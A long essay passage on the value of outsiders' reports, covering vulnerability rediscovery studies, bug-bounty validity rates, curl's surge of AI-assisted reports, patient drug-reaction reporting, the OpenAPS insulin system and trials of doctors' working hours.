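Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied that different people often do find the same flaw within a short time. Later estimates vary with the kind of flaw. In *Real-world zero-day software vulnerabilities* (2017), the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 per cent of them a year. It concluded that the protection from disclosing one "may be modest". Herr, Schneier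 and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that 12.7 per cent of the flaws they studied, all of which had been reported to software makers, had more than one independent discoverer. For Android, the share was 21.9 per cent in 2016 and 2017. People who hunt for bounties probably search the same popular products in similar ways, which would explain some of the difference.

None of these figures is high enough to satisfy Rescorla's condition easily. The secret flaws in RAND's collection had an average life of 6.9 years (Herr and Ablon, 2017, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*). At 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of rediscovery over that time is about a third, so secret attacks would have to do more than twice as much damage as public ones. If the total chance of rediscovery were 12.7 per cent, they would have to do nearly seven times as much.

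The other side of the comparison has changed much more since 2004. Patches spread slowly then, and Rescorla wrote that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive. Phones and browsers now update themselves, often before attackers have worked out how to use a flaw, so public attacks do far less damage than they would otherwise. Governments also use secret flaws to spy on chosen targets for years, so the harm from secret attacks may be very large. Rescorla's argument now seems fairly weak for products that update automatically, but it still has force for old routers and factory equipment that nobody patches.

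His second doubt was about whether finding flaws leaves noticeably fewer to find. He used 1997–2002 records from ICAT, a government database, to measure how fast discoveries slowed as programs aged. On the most favourable reading, half the flaws in a program would be found in about two and a half years. But the data were also consistent with no slowing at all, which would mean that researchers were finding too few flaws to noticeably reduce the number left.

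Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers care especially about security. They went through its old source code to find when each flaw had first appeared, because ICAT often did not record this. They identified 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, of which 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Their statistical model suggested that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end of the period.

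Progress was still slow, with half of the original flaws taking at least 2.6 years to be found. OpenBSD was also a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because, if even its security did not improve, less careful projects would be unlikely to do better. But its improvement doesn't show that less careful projects improve too. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer than old code.

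These studies had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws, so fewer reports may mean that fewer flaws remain, or that researchers got bored and moved on to something newer. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined a decade of flaws and found that factors outside the software influenced the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. The OpenBSD study is still better evidence than Rescorla's because its dates are more reliable. Its results make it likely that persistent searching improves a stable program, though they can't show how many break-ins the searching prevented.

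### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, was driving it on a highway near St Louis. They turned on the wipers, changed the radio station and cut the power to the wheels as a lorry came up behind him. Greenberg had agreed to the test, but the other drivers had not.

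The two men were security professionals from outside the car industry. They had told the maker, Fiat Chrysler, about their work months earlier, and the company had released a patch a few days before the article appeared. But owners had to install the patch from a USB stick or visit a dealer, and the company had not announced a recall. Three days after the article, it recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the operator of the cars' mobile network blocked the route the researchers had used.

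Greenberg was in the car during the attack, so the researchers' claim was plainly true. A recall followed within days, and American regulators treated a security flaw as a safety defect for the first time. It is much harder to show that the recall made anyone safer. No criminal is known to have attacked a Jeep this way, so the recall may have prevented some deaths or none. The order of events fits the economic model well. A private report produced a patch that few owners would have installed, and the recall came only after publicity. The two researchers later published most of their technical work but left out a part that a criminal would have needed to repeat the attack.

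### Voting machines

In January 2003 Bev Harris, a writer and publicist in Washington state who was investigating electronic voting, came across an unprotected website belonging to Diebold, a large maker of voting machines. It held thousands of the company's files, including source code. Harris could not judge the code herself, but she made the files available to people who could.

That July, four computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities, including Aviel Rubin and Dan Wallach, published an analysis of the code. They concluded that it fell far below even minimal security standards and that a voter could cast extra votes without anyone noticing. Diebold replied that the code was out of date and that election officials' procedures would prevent such attacks. But a consultancy hired by Maryland, which was buying the machines, also found a high risk of tampering.

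Diebold also used copyright law, sending legal demands to students who had posted its internal emails about the machines' problems and to the companies that hosted their websites. In 2004 a federal judge ruled that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and it paid $125,000 in damages and legal fees.

The scientists had code to study only because Harris had found it, and her claims would have remained a layperson's suspicions without their analysis. Over the following years most states replaced machines that kept only an electronic record with systems that used paper ballots, and by 2020 more than nine in ten American votes had a paper record. The scientists' warnings were an important reason for the change, though machine failures, lawsuits and Russian interference in the 2016 election also contributed. Nobody has shown that an attacker ever changed an American election result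 through one of the old machines, so the main benefit is that officials can now check disputed results.

In 2020, President Trump and his supporters said that computer fraud had cost him the election. Some cited the academic research on weak voting machines as evidence. In November, 59 specialists in election security, many of whom had spent years exposing those weaknesses, wrote that they knew of no credible evidence that anyone had altered the outcome in any state through computers. They called the claims they had seen either unsubstantiated or technically incoherent.

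The specialists had not changed their minds about the machines. A flaw in the code shows that someone could change votes, but a claim of fraud requires evidence that someone did, such as a paper count that disagrees with the electronic one. Georgia used Diebold's paperless machines from 2002 until it replaced them with machines that printed paper ballots for the 2020 elections. Its officials could therefore count about five million ballots by hand, and the count confirmed that Trump had lost the state.

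## Records of incoming reports and how many are real

Unlike case histories such as the Jeep's, bug bounties record outsiders' mistakes as well as their successes, because anyone can submit a report and the company has to decide whether to pay for it.

### What the first bounties received

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, started its bounty in January 2014 and received 1,920 reports in the first year (GitHub, 2015). Staff thought 869 of them deserved a closer look and found 73 new flaws, just under 4 per cent of the reports received. Facebook's engineers read 14,763 reports in 2013 and judged 687 valid, or 4.65 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Facebook paid 330 security researchers $1.5M in 2013* (2014). HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, put Google's rate of valid reports at 7 per cent in *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*.

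Facebook's rate has changed little since then. Its parent company, Meta, received about 25,000 submissions in 2021 and paid for just over 800, or 3 per cent (Meta, 2021). It paid for nearly 600 of nearly 10,000 in 2024 (Meta, *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025) and almost 800 of about 13,000 in 2025 (Meta, 2025), or about 6 per cent in each year.

These rates depend heavily on what the recipient counts. The Register (2016) reported that GitHub received 7,050 submissions in the first two years of its bug bounty programme, inspected 1,172 of them and paid for 102 flaws of medium or high severity. Counting every inspected submission as a success gives a rate of 17 per cent, while counting only those that were paid for gives 1.4 per cent.

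A report can also be correct but earn nothing because someone else sent it first. Bugcrowd, another bounty company, analysed 37,000 reports from 2013 to mid-2015. In its public programmes, 18 per cent were valid, 35 per cent were invalid and roughly 40 per cent were duplicates, according to SecurityWeek's *Invitation-Only Bug Bounty Programs Becoming More Popular*. Counting every report outside the 18 per cent as a mistake would more than double the error rate. Duplicates still take up reviewers' time, but many come from people who found a real flaw too late.

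### Invitations, scores and limits

Bounty companies have tried to keep out bad reports by screening the people who send them. Bugcrowd's invitation-only programmes had a valid-report rate of 36 per cent, twice that of its public ones. The companies mostly invite people who have done well before, so the difference mainly shows that past accuracy predicts future accuracy, not that an invitation makes anyone more careful.

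Before HackerOne gave researchers reputation scores based on their earlier reports, 14 per cent of reports led to a fix and 53 per cent were invalid. The rest were either duplicates of real flaws or problems that the recipient chose not to fix. The share that led to a fix rose to 20 per cent after HackerOne introduced the scores, and to 23 per cent after it limited how many reports people with low scores could send. By then the invalid share had fallen to 36 per cent. HackerOne had no comparison group and was advertising its own service, but the improvement is plausible because the top tenth of researchers found 80 per cent of the valid flaws, while the bottom half sent nearly 60 per cent of the invalid reports.

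Judging reporters by their record doesn't work for newcomers, who have none. LeeAnne Walters would have had no score when she first complained about the lead in her water. *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* describes how HackerOne let companies set a minimum score but gave people below it a few trial reports. This seems a good compromise, since it limits how much time any one stranger can waste without shutting strangers out.

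Reputation can also affect how reviewers judge a report once they read it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports and looked for pairs that described similar problems but received different verdicts. In these borderline cases, people with higher reputations tended to get the better verdict. Some of them may have explained the problem more convincingly, but a score meant for prioritizing reports may also influence whom reviewers believe.

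### Why people send reports they have not checked

Many invalid reports come from people who run an automatic scanner and forward whatever it finds. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built an economic model that explains why this is rational. A hacker spends t hours searching and v hours checking. Searching produces D(t) suspected flaws, of which a fraction Φ are real. Checking settles whether I(v) of them are real, and the hacker discards those that turn out to be false and reports everything else. If the bounty for a real flaw is b and an hour of the hacker's time is worth W, the hacker gains:

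b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

The bounty term does not include v, because a real flaw earns the same payment whether or not the hacker checked it first. Checking takes effort and earns nothing extra, so the hacker's best choice is not to check at all. Suppose a hacker has ten suspected flaws, two of them real, and the bounty is $500. Sending all ten earns $1,000, and so does spending a day weeding out the eight mistakes first. If the hacker sends all ten, the company has to investigate the mistakes itself. A larger bounty makes the hacker search for longer, but it doesn't lead to more checking.

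Laszka and his co-authors compared three remedies. A company can accept reports only from hackers whose accuracy is above a threshold, limit the number of reports each hacker sends, or reduce a hacker's earnings for each invalid report. In their simulations, 20 per cent of the hackers' discoveries were real. When all the hackers were equally good at checking, the accuracy threshold improved the company's net benefit by 70 per cent, the deduction by 69 per cent and the limit by 55 per cent. When some were much worse at checking than others, the threshold improved it by 31 per cent, the deduction by 52 per cent and the limit by 13 per cent. The deduction did best with a mixed group because it let each hacker decide how much checking was worthwhile, whereas a threshold held everyone to the same standard.

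The percentages come from invented values, so the ranking is more useful than the exact figures. In the simulations, strict rules can also drive away people who would have found something if the bounty is too low. A limit on the number of reports was the easiest rule to get wrong, because setting it slightly too low stopped good hackers from searching and setting it slightly too high had no effect.

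### What the rate means for a reviewer

If 5 per cent of reports are real, a reviewer reads 20 for every real flaw, compared with about seven if 15 per cent are real. Reviewers also make mistakes, which do more damage when few reports are real. The table shows what happens to 1,000 reports when a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones.

| | 5% real | 15% real |
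|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 50 | 150 |
| Real reports accepted | 45 | 135 |
| False reports accepted | 95 | 85 |
| Share of accepted reports that are real | 32% | 61% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but at the lower rate two thirds of the accepted reports are wrong. For 61 per cent of them to be right, the reviewer would have to accept only 3 per cent of false reports instead of 10. The same arithmetic applied to the NHTSA employee who screened drivers' complaints and applies to anyone now sorting through AI-written alignment research.

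An AI reviewer could read every report, but Zheng and colleagues found that the models of 2025 accepted far too many invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 91 per cent of the valid reports and about 72 per cent of the invalid ones. If 50 of 1,000 reports were real, a reviewer with those error rates would accept about 46 real reports and 689 false ones. Only 6 per cent of the accepted reports would be real, barely more than the 5 per cent in the unsorted pile. A smaller model trained on past decisions did better, but still accepted more than half of the invalid reports. Much stronger models have appeared since. The study's sample also can't show how many incoming reports are real. It was unusual in that 86 per cent of its reports were valid, and it contained only published reports, when people have little reason to publish their failures.

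### Seven years of reports to curl

The best public record from a single project comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on incoming reports. In September 2025, three or four arrived each week and a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.

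The curl project started paying for reports through HackerOne in April 2019. Over the next five and a half years it received 477, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*, on Stenberg's blog daniel.haxx.se. The team confirmed 73 of them, or about 15 per cent, as security flaws. Another 92 described bugs that didn't affect security, and 311 described no real problem. The project paid out $84,260, and Stenberg called the bounty an undisputed success. He didn't mind the junk much, because he could dismiss most of it within minutes. He found long, well-written reports of imaginary flaws more of a burden, because they took longer to dismiss.

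By 2025 AI chatbots could produce such reports in seconds, and that year the share of reports that were valid fell below 5 per cent. In July Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of the year's reports were AI-written junk, too few to explain the whole fall. If 5 of every 100 reports were real and 20 were AI junk, only about 6 per cent of the other 80 were real, less than half the old rate. Either the team failed to recognise many AI-written reports, or people were also writing worse reports themselves.

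The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project moved its reports to GitHub, found that GitHub did not work well enough and went back to HackerOne in March without the payments. By April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of valid reports had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, with nearly all of them now involving AI.

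This was much better for curl's users but not for its maintainers. In the time it took to receive 100 reports in 2025, the team now received 200. The number of real flaws among them rose from about 5 to about 31, and the number of false alarms or ordinary bugs rose from about 95 to about 169. The team had six times as many flaws to fix and nearly twice as many other reports to read. In *The pressure*, a post on daniel.haxx.se from late May, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on the reports and that his wife had become worried about his hours.

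The curl project closed its reporting form for July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In his security posts on daniel.haxx.se, he writes that the maintainers were relieved and went back to working on features. He knew of no harm from the pause but said it was too early to be sure.

Almost all the flaws found in curl in 2026 were minor until 15 September, when Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported one that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Tong found it with the company's OSS Scanner, which looks for flaws in free software. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. An attack would have needed an unlikely combination of conditions, but the flaw was one of the worst in curl for years, and a team that had stopped reading reports would have missed it. The release fixed 24 flaws in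 all, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*, of 16 October 2026.

Soon afterwards, about ten reports a day were arriving, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. The team decided that from 26 October people should post flaws of low or medium severity in public, because the maintainers could no longer handle all the private reports. Stenberg (2026) explained the decision in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, and hoped that more people would help to assess and fix these flaws. The project thus gave up coordinated disclosure for minor flaws, which gave attackers a little more time to use them.

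In November, OSS Scanner sent the curl team 45 supposed security flaws at once. The team confirmed five of them, or 11 per cent (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The share confirmed as security flaws, which is the usual measure, was lower than for the reports of 2019 to 2024. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 per cent, identified something to fix, compared with about 35 per cent in the earlier period. Stenberg noted that no user had ever run into most of these problems, so fixing them probably made little difference to anyone's safety.

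The team confirmed none of the eight reports it received in the week before the 21 November 2026 issue of *Daniel's week*. By the 5 December issue, Stenberg had 19 confirmed flaws ready to announce with the next release and had put off reading another 25 findings from Anthropic until after that release. He said reports had become harder to count because most now went straight to GitHub.

### Why the rate recovered

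We can't tell whether curl's bounty attracted the junk reports or whether ending it solved the problem. The payments, the reporting platform and the AI tools all changed within a few months, and there is no otherwise identical project that changed only one of them.

The platform is the least likely explanation, because curl used HackerOne both when the rate was below 5 per cent and when it was back above 15. The weeks on GitHub may have deterred some casual reporters, but probably not for long.

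Better AI tools probably explain most of the change. Stenberg informally polled other maintainers in April, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had noticed the same trend. Not all of these projects had stopped paying bounties that winter, so ending bounties can't explain the trend in all of them. The tools had also made checking easier. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that a working demonstration of a flaw, once a difficult part of the job, now took "just a prompt or two".

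Ending the payments may still have helped. In the model by Laszka and his co-authors, removing the bounty removes the reason to send unchecked reports. But in that model nobody searches for flaws without a bounty, and curl received more reports than ever after the payments ended. Some people evidently search for other reasons, such as public credit, a wish to help or the chance to show off a product. Meta kept paying, and its valid-report rate was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, so a bounty did not make a collapse in that rate inevitable, even when AI-written junk was common.

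Publicity probably added to the number of reports as well. In May Stenberg wrote that Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had labeled five flaws in curl as confirmed, and that his team accepted one of them. AISLE (2026), a company that sells a rival tool, says this post led to a surge in research and reports. The recent figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones because the team has raised its standard for a minor security flaw, so a report it confirmed in 2024 might count as an ordinary bug today.

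### Patients who report side effects

Drug regulators began asking outsiders for reports long before software companies did. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report suspected side effects. The scheme began accepting reports directly from patients in 2005. Many professionals had expected patients to send vague complaints about trivial symptoms.

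In 2011, Anthony Avery and colleagues compared 5,180 reports of suspected drug reactions from patients with 20,949 from health professionals, all from the two years after October 2005. Similar shares of each group's reports were serious. Patients typically listed three suspected reactions per report and professionals two, and the groups tended to report different drugs and reactions. Patients also described their symptoms in more detail and more often explained how the symptoms had affected their lives.

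A single report can rarely show that a drug caused a symptom, so regulators look for patterns. One common method compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all others. If 10 of 200 reports about a drug mention headaches (5 per cent), compared with 200 of 10,000 reports about other drugs (2 per cent), the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of at least 2 usually counts as a signal, a possible side effect that deserves investigation, if it is based on three or more cases and is unlikely to be due to chance.

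When Avery's team added the patients' reports to the professionals', 47 new signals of serious reactions appeared. These were statistical warnings, and further work was needed to show which were real side effects. Some signals in the professionals' reports also disappeared, though fewer than were gained. In the headache example, suppose patients send 50 reports about the drug, 5 of which mention headaches, and 2,500 about other drugs, 500 of which mention headaches. Headaches then appear in 6 per cent of all reports about the drug and 5.6 per cent of those about other drugs, so the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the signal disappears. Regulators can avoid this loss by also analysing the patients' and professionals' reports separately.

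Patients can also describe effects that professionals' reports obscure. After the BBC broadcast a programme about the antidepressant paroxetine in 2002, viewers sent in 1,374 emails. Charles Medawar and Andrew Herxheimer compared these with professionals' reports to the regulator. Many users described sensations like electric shocks in the head when they stopped taking the drug, whereas the official records tended to list such experiences under general medical terms. Because the emails came from people who chose to write in, they could not show how common the shocks were, but they made it much clearer what to look for.

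A regulator that looks for patterns can tolerate many mistaken reports if the mistakes are scattered across different drugs and symptoms. Curl's maintainers can't, because each report describes a different flaw that someone has to check. But looking for patterns can fail badly when many people make the same mistake at once. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients. The national monitoring centre, which accepts reports from patients as well as professionals, had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change it received more than 1,400. Tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets, and Kate Faasse and colleagues found that reports of particular symptoms had risen after television news mentioned them.

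## Experiments and trials that test outsiders' contributions

Curl's records show how many outside reports were real, but not how many of those flaws the maintainers would have found themselves. Finding that out requires a comparison. Researchers have made a few comparisons that bear on outsiders, in studies of prize contests, the deaths of famous scientists, the scoring of grant proposals, a home-made medical device and the working hours of young doctors. None of these studies gave amateurs and professionals the same task, so each answers only part of the question.

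### Whether outsiders solve problems that insiders cannot

In 2001 InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, began publishing research problems on behalf of other companies, most of which had already failed to solve them. Anyone with internet access could register. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) covers 166 of these contests, with a typical prize of $25,000. On average, 240 people read a problem's full description and ten sent a solution. Scientists at the company that set the problem judged the entries without knowing who sent them, and awarded prizes for 49 of the problems, or 30 per cent.

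That is an impressive share of problems that the companies' own laboratories had mostly failed to solve, but only 75 of roughly 1,640 entries won. That rate, just under 5 per cent, is about the same as the share of reports that Facebook judged valid in 2013, though the comparison is loose because a sound entry could lose to a better one.

To find out who won, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had sent solutions and got 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own field on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, after adjustment for hours worked, familiarity with similar problems and the choice to enter.

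The proposed explanation is that people from different fields frame a problem differently, and a problem that is hard in one framing may be easy in another. A circle, for example, is complicated to describe in x and y coordinates but simple to describe as all the points at one distance from a centre. In one case Jeppesen and Lakhani cite, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a company had thought was a chemistry problem.

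The evidence for this result is weaker than Works in Progress suggests when it states as a plain rule that more distant solvers were more likely to win. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out entries by teams, chance would have produced an effect as large about one time in nine. Solvers also rated their own distance from the problem, and winners did so after learning that they had won. Another finding, that women were considerably more likely to win than men, rests on seven female winners.

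The winners were hardly amateurs either. About two thirds of the people surveyed had doctorates, and most winners had built on existing solutions. Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours, compared with 33 for losers. The study therefore supports asking specialists from other fields, a much narrower claim than that a fresh perspective matters more than training.

Peter Duesberg also came from a neighbouring field, and he was disastrously wrong about HIV. One difference is that a company could test a solver's chemistry and refuse to pay if it failed. The companies had also defined the problems in two or three pages that included the criteria for success. Britain's Parliament also set a criterion in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea to within a stated accuracy. LeeAnne Walters had to convince officials in Flint that there was a problem, and nobody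 had specified in advance what would count as proof.

The choice of problems also favoured solvers from distant fields. Companies usually posted a problem after their own staff had tried the familiar methods, so the remaining problems were more likely to need unfamiliar methods. If a company has a new chemistry problem and hasn't yet tried the familiar methods, it should probably still ask a chemist first.

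### Whether fields keep outsiders out

Unlike contests, which invite outsiders in, an established field may put them off. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that newcomers flourish after eminent scientists die. It compared the subfields of 452 leading American life scientists who died while still active, between 1975 and 2003, with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

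The number of papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group, while the number by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 per cent. The rise was largest among the most influential papers, with non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 per cent for citations increasing by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers did not increase. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before.

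Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking their rivals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and only three had edited journals. Newcomers seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. There is weaker evidence that the stars' former co-authors kept people out, since fewer newcomers arrived where those co-authors had influence over grants or journals.

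The newcomers did not publish more in total. Their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done in other subjects, so the study can't show that science as a whole gained. They were also working scientists, and their papers mostly added to the subfield's accepted ideas without overturning them. In the case histories, they most resemble the ecologists who said that physicists had crowded them out of the official advice on Chernobyl. A safety agency that wants to hear from people like them may have to invite them, because they may never try to enter the field on their own.

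Outsiders who put forward an idea still need somebody to judge it. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in a real research grant competition at an American medical school. They sent each of 142 researchers 15 proposals chosen at random from a pool of 150, which gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reading them.

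Specialists, the reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal, scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so differences in proposal quality can't explain the gap. Specialists most likely noticed more faults. Boudreau and colleagues also found evidence that specialists ranked proposals more meaningfully than larger groups of less expert reviewers, especially near the top. An agency that gave outside claims to generalists would therefore probably be more lenient toward outsiders but worse at identifying the good claims.

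Reviewers also marked down the most novel proposals. The experimenters measured each proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in a large database of medical papers. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. However, nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, and among the more conventional proposals a little novelty raised the score.

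This result is less secure than the one about specialists, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. It comes from 689 of the scores, adjusted for the author's publications and the proposal's subject and format. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse. Most unusual ideas fail, so some penalty is reasonable. To find out whether reviewers penalize novelty too heavily, a funder would have to pay for a random sample of the novel proposals they rejected and see how the research turned out.

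### Whether a device built by amateurs works

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, and too much can leave a person unconscious within hours. By the early 2010s, patients could wear a sensor that measured glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivered insulin, but they still had to decide how much to give, including at night.

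Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes and had no training in medicine or engineering, was afraid of sleeping through her glucose sensor's alarm. She and her partner, a network engineer, used code from other patients and parents who had worked out how to read the sensor's data and send commands to certain old insulin pumps. The pumps accepted those commands because of a security weakness, and the manufacturer later recalled them for it.

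Their system, OpenAPS, runs in a loop that repeats every five minutes. A small computer reads the glucose level, estimates how much of the earlier insulin is still working, predicts where the level is heading, and then raises or lowers the pump's background rate. Each change expires after about half an hour, so if the computer fails, the pump goes back to its normal settings. Lewis had a working loop by the end of 2013, almost three years before the FDA approved the first commercial system of this type. The couple released the code and instructions free in 2015, according to The Hospitalist (2022), and other volunteers adapted the method for phones.

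The early evidence came from enthusiasts. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop, a similar free system. The share of time they spent in the target glucose range rose from 67 to 73 per cent over six months. But the study had no comparison group, and on average these people already managed their diabetes well.

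A 24-week randomised trial in New Zealand provided much better evidence. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) assigned 44 people to a phone version of OpenAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor that did not adjust insulin automatically. About half the participants were children.

| Time in target range | At the start | Last two weeks |
|---|---|---|
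| Open-source system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day, with a plausible range of 9 to 19 points. Everyone knew which system they had, but a sensor recorded the results, which left little room for wishful thinking to affect them. Lewis, a patient, was one of the researchers and so helped run a trial of her own invention, whereas AIDS activists had won changes to who could join a trial.

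Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a serious lack of insulin. That is reassuring, but the 44 people using the system accumulated only about 20 years of use between them, which is enough to rule out only rates above roughly one severe episode per seven years of use. The system also ran on modified software and a pump not yet on sale, so the trial tested the method more than people's ability to assemble the system at home.

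The amateurs' version seems about as good as commercial systems that also adjust insulin automatically. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a second trial, with only 20 people and four weeks of use. Its results were similar to those of commercial products. De Bock had helped to run the New Zealand trial, so this is not a detached opinion. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion from the records of young patients in British Columbia, who had chosen their own systems. The amateurs mainly gave patients a few extra years of automatic control.

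Regulators were cautious at first. In May 2019 the FDA warned patients about unauthorised combinations of diabetes devices, after one user was treated for an insulin overdose. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency doubted whether users fully understood the risks. An international group of clinicians later advised doctors to support patients who chose open-source systems, without recommending them to everyone, according to AJMC's *New Guidelines Offer Advice for Clinicians as Open Source Automated Insulin Grows*.

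On 23 January 2023, four months after the New Zealand results appeared, the FDA cleared a version of Loop submitted by Tidepool, a non-profit group. Tidepool calls it the first community-led invention in diabetes to receive clearance. The trial deserves little credit for this, because the FDA had received the application by the end of 2020, according to Stanford Health Care, and Loop uses a different algorithm from the one in the trial. The product was still not on sale in 2024, according to the review *Closed-loop systems*, but in 2025 a company began selling a pump that runs Tidepool's software. The original free apps remain unapproved, but tens of thousands of people use them, according to ADCES's *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open Source AID Systems*.

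The insulin systems pass the three tests about as well as Flint does. The method works, many patients adopted it, and their blood sugar improved. No trial has lasted long enough to count cases of blindness or kidney failure, but a large American trial had shown by 1993 that lowering blood sugar prevents such damage. That makes blood sugar a more reliable stand-in than the CD4 counts that misled AIDS researchers. Patients also had unusually good conditions for learning, because they got a new reading every five minutes and anyone could inspect the code. Builders had a strong reason to be careful, since they or their children were usually the ones a mistake would hurt.

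### Whether a reform that an outsider won did any good

Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, died in a New York hospital in March 1984, hours after being admitted with a fever and agitation. Two trainee doctors had treated her, and one, less than a year out of medical school, was looking after about 40 patients that night. Libby's father, Sidney Zion, was a lawyer and journalist with no medical training. He learned that trainees often worked 36 hours at a stretch and around 100 hours a week, and he used his newspaper contacts to turn his daughter's death into a public scandal.

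A grand jury declined to charge the doctors but criticised trainees' hours and supervision. In 1989 New York limited trainees to an average of 80 hours a week and, in most cases, 24 hours at a time. The body that accredits American training programmes adopted an 80-hour weekly limit nationally in 2003. In 2011 it also limited first-year trainees to 16-hour shifts.

Zion was right that the system was dangerous, but long hours may not have killed his daughter. She most likely died because the doctors gave her a painkiller that reacts badly with the antidepressant she was taking. Few doctors, rested or not, knew about that reaction. In 1995 a civil jury found the hospital negligent for leaving one trainee in charge of so many patients, but found that this had not caused her death. Bertrand Bell, the physician who led the commission behind New York's rules, argued that better supervision mattered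 more than shorter hours.

Two large trials later tested part of the reform. FIRST, led by the surgeon Karl Bilimoria, covered surgical trainees, and iCOMPARE covered trainees in internal medicine. Both randomly assigned whole training programmes to a standard or a flexible group. The standard group followed the 2011 limits, while the flexible group could ignore those on shift length and rest between shifts.

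| | FIRST | iCOMPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Training programmes | 117 | 63 |
| Year | 2014–15 | 2015–16 |
| Outcome within 30 days | Death or serious complication | Death (Medicare patients) |
| Standard rules | 9.0% | 12.2%, down from 12.7% the year before |
| Flexible rules | 9.1% | 12.5%, down from 12.6% the year before |

Both groups kept the 80-hour week, and the trials compared two ways of arranging those hours. No hospital went back to the 100-hour weeks of 1984, so the trials provide very little evidence about the main limit that Zion's campaign had won. Many people still took the results to mean that limiting doctors' hours does nothing for patients.

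The results also don't rule out harm. The researchers wanted to show that flexible rules were not much worse than standard ones. In iCOMPARE, "much worse" meant that the change in the death rate was at least one percentage point higher than under standard rules. The upper end of the plausible range was 0.93 points, so the trial met its target, but its results were still compatible with about nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

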